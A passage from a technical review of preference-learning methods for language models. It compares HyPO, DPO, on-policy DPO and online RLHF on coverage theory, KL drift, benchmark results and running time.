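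The proof of the upper bound probably goes wrong where it drops the well-covered directions from a sum. Their terms are small only if the old pairs used in training far outnumber the new ones, and γ of order T does not ensure this. With d = 100, d_hyb = 10 and γ = T = 10,000, the 90 dropped directions would typically contribute several times as much as the 10 that remain. A large body of old data may well reduce the number of new labels needed, but this proof does not show a tenfold reduction.

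Bose and colleagues tested HPO on a synthetic problem with 500 possible responses, 100 features and random reward weights. HPO started with 500 old pairs drawn from the reference policy, too few for the offline methods to find a good policy. With the same total number of old and new pairs, HPO ended closer to the optimum than the online and offline alternatives did. The experiment used no language model or human judgements.

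### What labels on fresh samples add

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study on-policy DPO, a simpler way to use new labels that has no optimism term. The current policy generates a batch of response pairs, an annotator labels them, and training on that batch with the ordinary DPO loss produces the next policy.

The analysis assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and policies whose log ratios to π_ref are linear in a set of features. It measures coverage by how much more the features vary, in the worst direction, under the optimal policy than under the sampling policy that generates the data. C is the largest value of this measure over all sampling policies whose parameters are within a distance R of the optimal policy's parameters.

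Kim and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from n labelled pairs drawn from π_ref has a worst-case parameter error of at least order √(C/n), ignoring the number of features. Such a method therefore needs at least about C/ε² labels to reach an error of ε.

On-policy DPO avoids this limit because its data improves. A first batch of about C labels brings the policy closer to the optimum. Responses from the improved policy cover the optimum better, so the next batch of the same size is more informative. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. If β is about 1/R, the total number of labels needed is about the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε).

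With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, an offline method needs about 1,000,000 labels in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about 40,000, spread over four rounds. Both need roughly C labels to get started, so labeling new responses does not make up for a reference policy that almost never produces good ones.

HyPO also samples from the current policy, but its samples don't have this effect because they add no information about what people prefer. The log ratio of a sampled response depends only on π and π_ref, both of which the developer already has. Kim and colleagues' lower bound applies to every method that learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs drawn from π_ref, so it should apply to HyPO. It also applies to ordinary online RLHF, because the reward model learns only from the original pairs.

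How much new labels help depends on how reliable the annotator is. Kim and colleagues assume an annotator who follows the true preference probabilities, and note that the policy would otherwise converge to the annotator's preferences. In practice, the annotator is often another AI model. The gains also vary between models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports that pairs generated during training were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. Its explanation is that a model early in preference training benefits most from diverse responses, which its own samples may not provide.

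Two other methods have similar names, but neither samples from the policy during training. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) adds rewards for goals such as low toxicity to DPO-style training. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Hybrid-DPO, also abbreviated to HyPO, which changes the DPO loss to ignore the reference policy on pairs where that policy favours the rejected response.

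## Experimental results, cost and the remaining gap to online RLHF

### Summarization

Song and colleagues first tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries and human choices between pairs of summaries. They fine-tuned two open Pythia language models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on the human-written summaries to obtain π_ref for each. They then trained each model with DPO and, separately, with HyPO, using one pass through about 93,000 labelled pairs and β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared 600 of the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary, averaged over three training runs.

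Song and colleagues did not run PPO. They concede that HyPO performs worse than PPO, citing results from *REBEL* (2024), whose setup they mostly followed. The table includes those results. In "iterative DPO", a reward model labels pairs of fresh responses and the policy trains on them with the DPO loss.

| Method | Source | Win rate, 1.4B | Reverse KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | Reverse KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
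| DPO | Song and colleagues | 42.2% | 44.9 | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| HyPO | Song and colleagues | 46.4% | 27.1 | 50.5% | 49.0 |
| DPO | *REBEL* | 42.7% | 29.6 | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | *REBEL* | 47.2% | 29.7 | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | *REBEL* | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO at both model sizes and drifted less from π_ref. The drop in KL is the clearer result, because the win rate at 1.4B rose by only 4.3 points and runs of the same method varied with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. When Song and colleagues trained the 2.8B model for five passes instead of one, DPO again drifted further from π_ref than HyPO.

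The penalty's weight was only λ = 0.0001. At 1.4B, DPO and HyPO differ in KL by 17.8, which changes HyPO's objective by only 0.0018. For comparison, the DPO loss starts at 0.69. If both runs had reached the optimum of their own objectives, HyPO would have 40% less drift, and its DPO loss would be at most 0.0018 higher per example. Real runs stop short of the optimum, but the result fits the theory that much of the drift under DPO has little effect on the DPO loss.

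The theory's KL constraint would not have ruled out DPO's policy at 2.8B, because its KL of 69 was already within the limit. DPO's summaries had an average reward-model score of 2.43, so the reward bound R′ is at least that large and the limit 2R′/β is at least 97. HyPO's drift is also large. Its KL of 27 means that a typical response is around 5 × 10¹¹ times as likely under the trained policy as under π_ref.

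The HyPO paper reports no control run of DPO with a larger β, which should also reduce drift. The nearest substitute is the 1.4B DPO policy in *REBEL*, which has almost the same KL as HyPO and a win rate 3.7 points lower. But comparing win rates across the two papers is risky because their DPO results at 2.8B differ by 9.3 points, which is more than HyPO gained over DPO.

Comparing gains within each paper is safer. PPO beat DPO by 9.0 points at 1.4B parameters and by 13.7 at 2.8B, while HyPO beat DPO by 4.3 and 6.1. On this rough measure, HyPO closed a little under half of the gap between DPO and PPO.

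The results in *REBEL* also suggest that drift matters. At 2.8B, the reward model scored DPO's summaries about as highly as PPO's (2.40 and 2.37), yet DPO's win rate was almost 14 points lower and its KL more than twice as high. Drift toward summaries that the reward model overrates would explain this pattern.

### General chat

For chat, Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many different models. To save computation, they updated only the last four layers. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations on a 10-point scale. The Open LLM leaderboard average covers five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

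| Benchmark | Untuned model | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 25.3% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 8.31 | 8.08 | 8.43 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.89 | 7.41 | 7.75 |
| MT-Bench, average | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| Open LLM leaderboard, average | 65.07 | 65.34 | 65.51 |

On MT-Bench, HyPO's average matched the untuned model's, while DPO's was lower. The leaderboard averages are within half a point of each other, and both methods lost about a point on grade-school mathematics.

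HyPO's gain on AlpacaEval may come partly from a length penalty, so it can't be attributed to the KL term alone. In the chat run, the penalty for each fresh response was log(π/π_ref) + 0.02|y|, where |y| is the response's length, so an extra 100 tokens added 2 to the penalty. Song and colleagues list no length term for DPO. HyPO's lead over DPO is 1.3 points before AlpacaEval's length correction and 2.3 points after it, as one would expect if HyPO's answers were shorter. Song and colleagues also report no repeated runs for chat, and with 805 prompts in the benchmark, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points.

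### Running time

On TL;DR, training took 1 to 2 hours with DPO and 4 to 5 hours with HyPO, using four GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. On chat, with λ = 0.0002 and eight A100 GPUs, DPO took 3 hours and HyPO took 18. HyPO's slowdown relative to DPO is larger on chat, probably because the model must generate responses one token at a time and chat responses are longer than the summaries, which have at most 53 tokens.

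Song and colleagues write in their abstract that HyPO preserves DPO's "computation and memory efficiency". HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value network, so the claim about memory is fair, but a sixfold increase in training time is inconsistent with preserving computational efficiency.

Iterative DPO in *REBEL* also generates two responses per prompt, so it and HyPO should need similar amounts of generation. But HyPO avoids the work of training and running a reward model. This advantage matters less when a good reward model is already publicly available.

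### An independent test

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared HyPO with DPO on two starting models and two preference datasets. Their method, also called SIMPLEMIX, trains with the ordinary DPO loss on an equal mixture of existing and new pairs. The starting model generates the new responses before training, and a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model picks the better and worse ones. "On-policy DPO" in the table uses only the new pairs. The scores are AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, corrected for length.

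| Starting model and dataset | DPO on existing pairs | On-policy DPO | HyPO | SIMPLEMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 27.9% | 29.4% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 27.2% | 29.1% |

HyPO gained 3.9, 0.0, 3.5 and 2.3 points over DPO on existing pairs. On the average of eight other benchmarks, it never gained more than 0.4 points. SIMPLEMIX beat HyPO every time on both measures, but the comparison is uneven because the reward model provided information about preferences that HyPO did not have.

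HyPO also beat on-policy DPO in all four cases, although on-policy DPO used labels from the same reward model. The on-policy baseline was probably weak, so this result is weaker support for HyPO than it looks. In *REBEL*, DPO on labelled samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of one of these models, raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.9% to 44.9%. Li and Khashabi's on-policy DPO raised it only from 24.4% to 27.3% with Llama-3.1 and UltraFeedback. The reward models and settings differed, and Li and Khashabi acknowledge that they may not have found the best settings.

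The paper also leaves some doubt about which penalty was used. Its formula for HyPO weights each fresh response by π/π_ref instead of log(π/π_ref). Taken literally, this would give half the gradient of a chi-squared penalty, the kind that Huang and colleagues recommend, and would produce enormous weights for long responses. The same formula omits the π from log π(y|x), so a misprint seems more likely than a different algorithm. The paper's list of settings also gives no value for λ.

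Tests of HyPO by other groups are rare. The "HyPO" that Yuan and colleagues tested is their own method.

### Judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also worked on HyPO, call poor coverage "certainly a contributing factor" in the advantage of online training but doubt that it explains the whole advantage. One reason they give is that DPO with an added reverse KL penalty still performs worse than full online training.

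They suggest that a reward model's task is easier than a policy's. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token in light of everything that could follow. DPO's implicit reward shares the policy's difficulty because it is a sum of token log ratios. If good summaries are easier to recognize than to write, a modest number of labels may be enough to learn the reward but not the policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

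To isolate this effect, Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both online and offline training on TL;DR. They trained the reward model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, on the same human labels used for offline training. In online training, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and training used the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The online version performed clearly better. Online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same labels.

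Several further experiments tested the explanation:

- On held-out pairs, the ordinary reward model predicted preferences best. A policy trained to classify pairs by its own token probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The three methods ranked in the same order when Swamy and colleagues used each one to pick the best of many sampled summaries.
- A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is a fairly simple task.
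- Adding prompts, which nearly tripled the online training data, barely helped. This counts against the idea that online training wins merely because extra samples make optimization easier.
- With two-word summaries, where generating should be about as easy as judging, an online round improved the offline policy by about one point at most.
- With a reward that counts word overlap with a hidden human summary, the online round brought no improvement. A judge would need to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it.

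The first two findings are the most persuasive. The experiment with two-word summaries fits the coverage explanation just as well, because far fewer responses are plausible and the data covers them better. With the word-overlap reward, the reward model may have failed to learn anything useful.

Another experiment gives some support to the coverage explanation. The human-labelled pairs in TL;DR came from many different policies. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs generated by π_ref and labelled by GPT-4o, both methods trained on responses from the same source, and a first online round starting from π_ref no longer beat offline DPO. An online round starting from the offline DPO policy still helped.

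Swamy and colleagues' explanation complements the one based on coverage. Song and colleagues' guarantees depend on coverage and on the reward error on the data. They assume this error is the same for DPO and RLHF, but the held-out comparisons suggest that it is larger for DPO. Swamy and colleagues' account could also explain why HyPO closes only part of the gap. The penalty limits drift, but HyPO still learns its reward in DPO's token-by-token form, which is harder to learn.

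### How fresh the samples need to be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the model that generates responses receives the latest weights. Every version started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same reward model to label chat responses and the same automatic answer checker for mathematics. In the offline version, the starting model generated all the responses, so the data met the theory's assumption that responses come from π_ref.

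| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9% | not reported |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, new weights every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Fresh samples helped a great deal, but slightly stale ones worked almost as well. Training on slightly stale samples, called "semi-online" training, lets developers generate many responses in parallel. HyPO might save time in the same way, although its gradient formula assumes samples from the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues found chat training too unstable when they updated the sampling model only every 100 steps. The chat scores may overstate the benefit of online training, because the reward model favoured long answers and responses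 grew longer during training.

Every fresh response in these experiments carried a reward, which can itself correct drift, so unlabelled samples may not bring the same benefit. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), offline DPO with a low β stopped producing correctly formatted output, while GRPO kept the format even with a weak KL penalty. Each badly formatted response received a reward of −1 during GRPO training, which corrected the error directly.

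Developers are still working out how to combine offline and online data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compares several ways of combining offline and online DPO.
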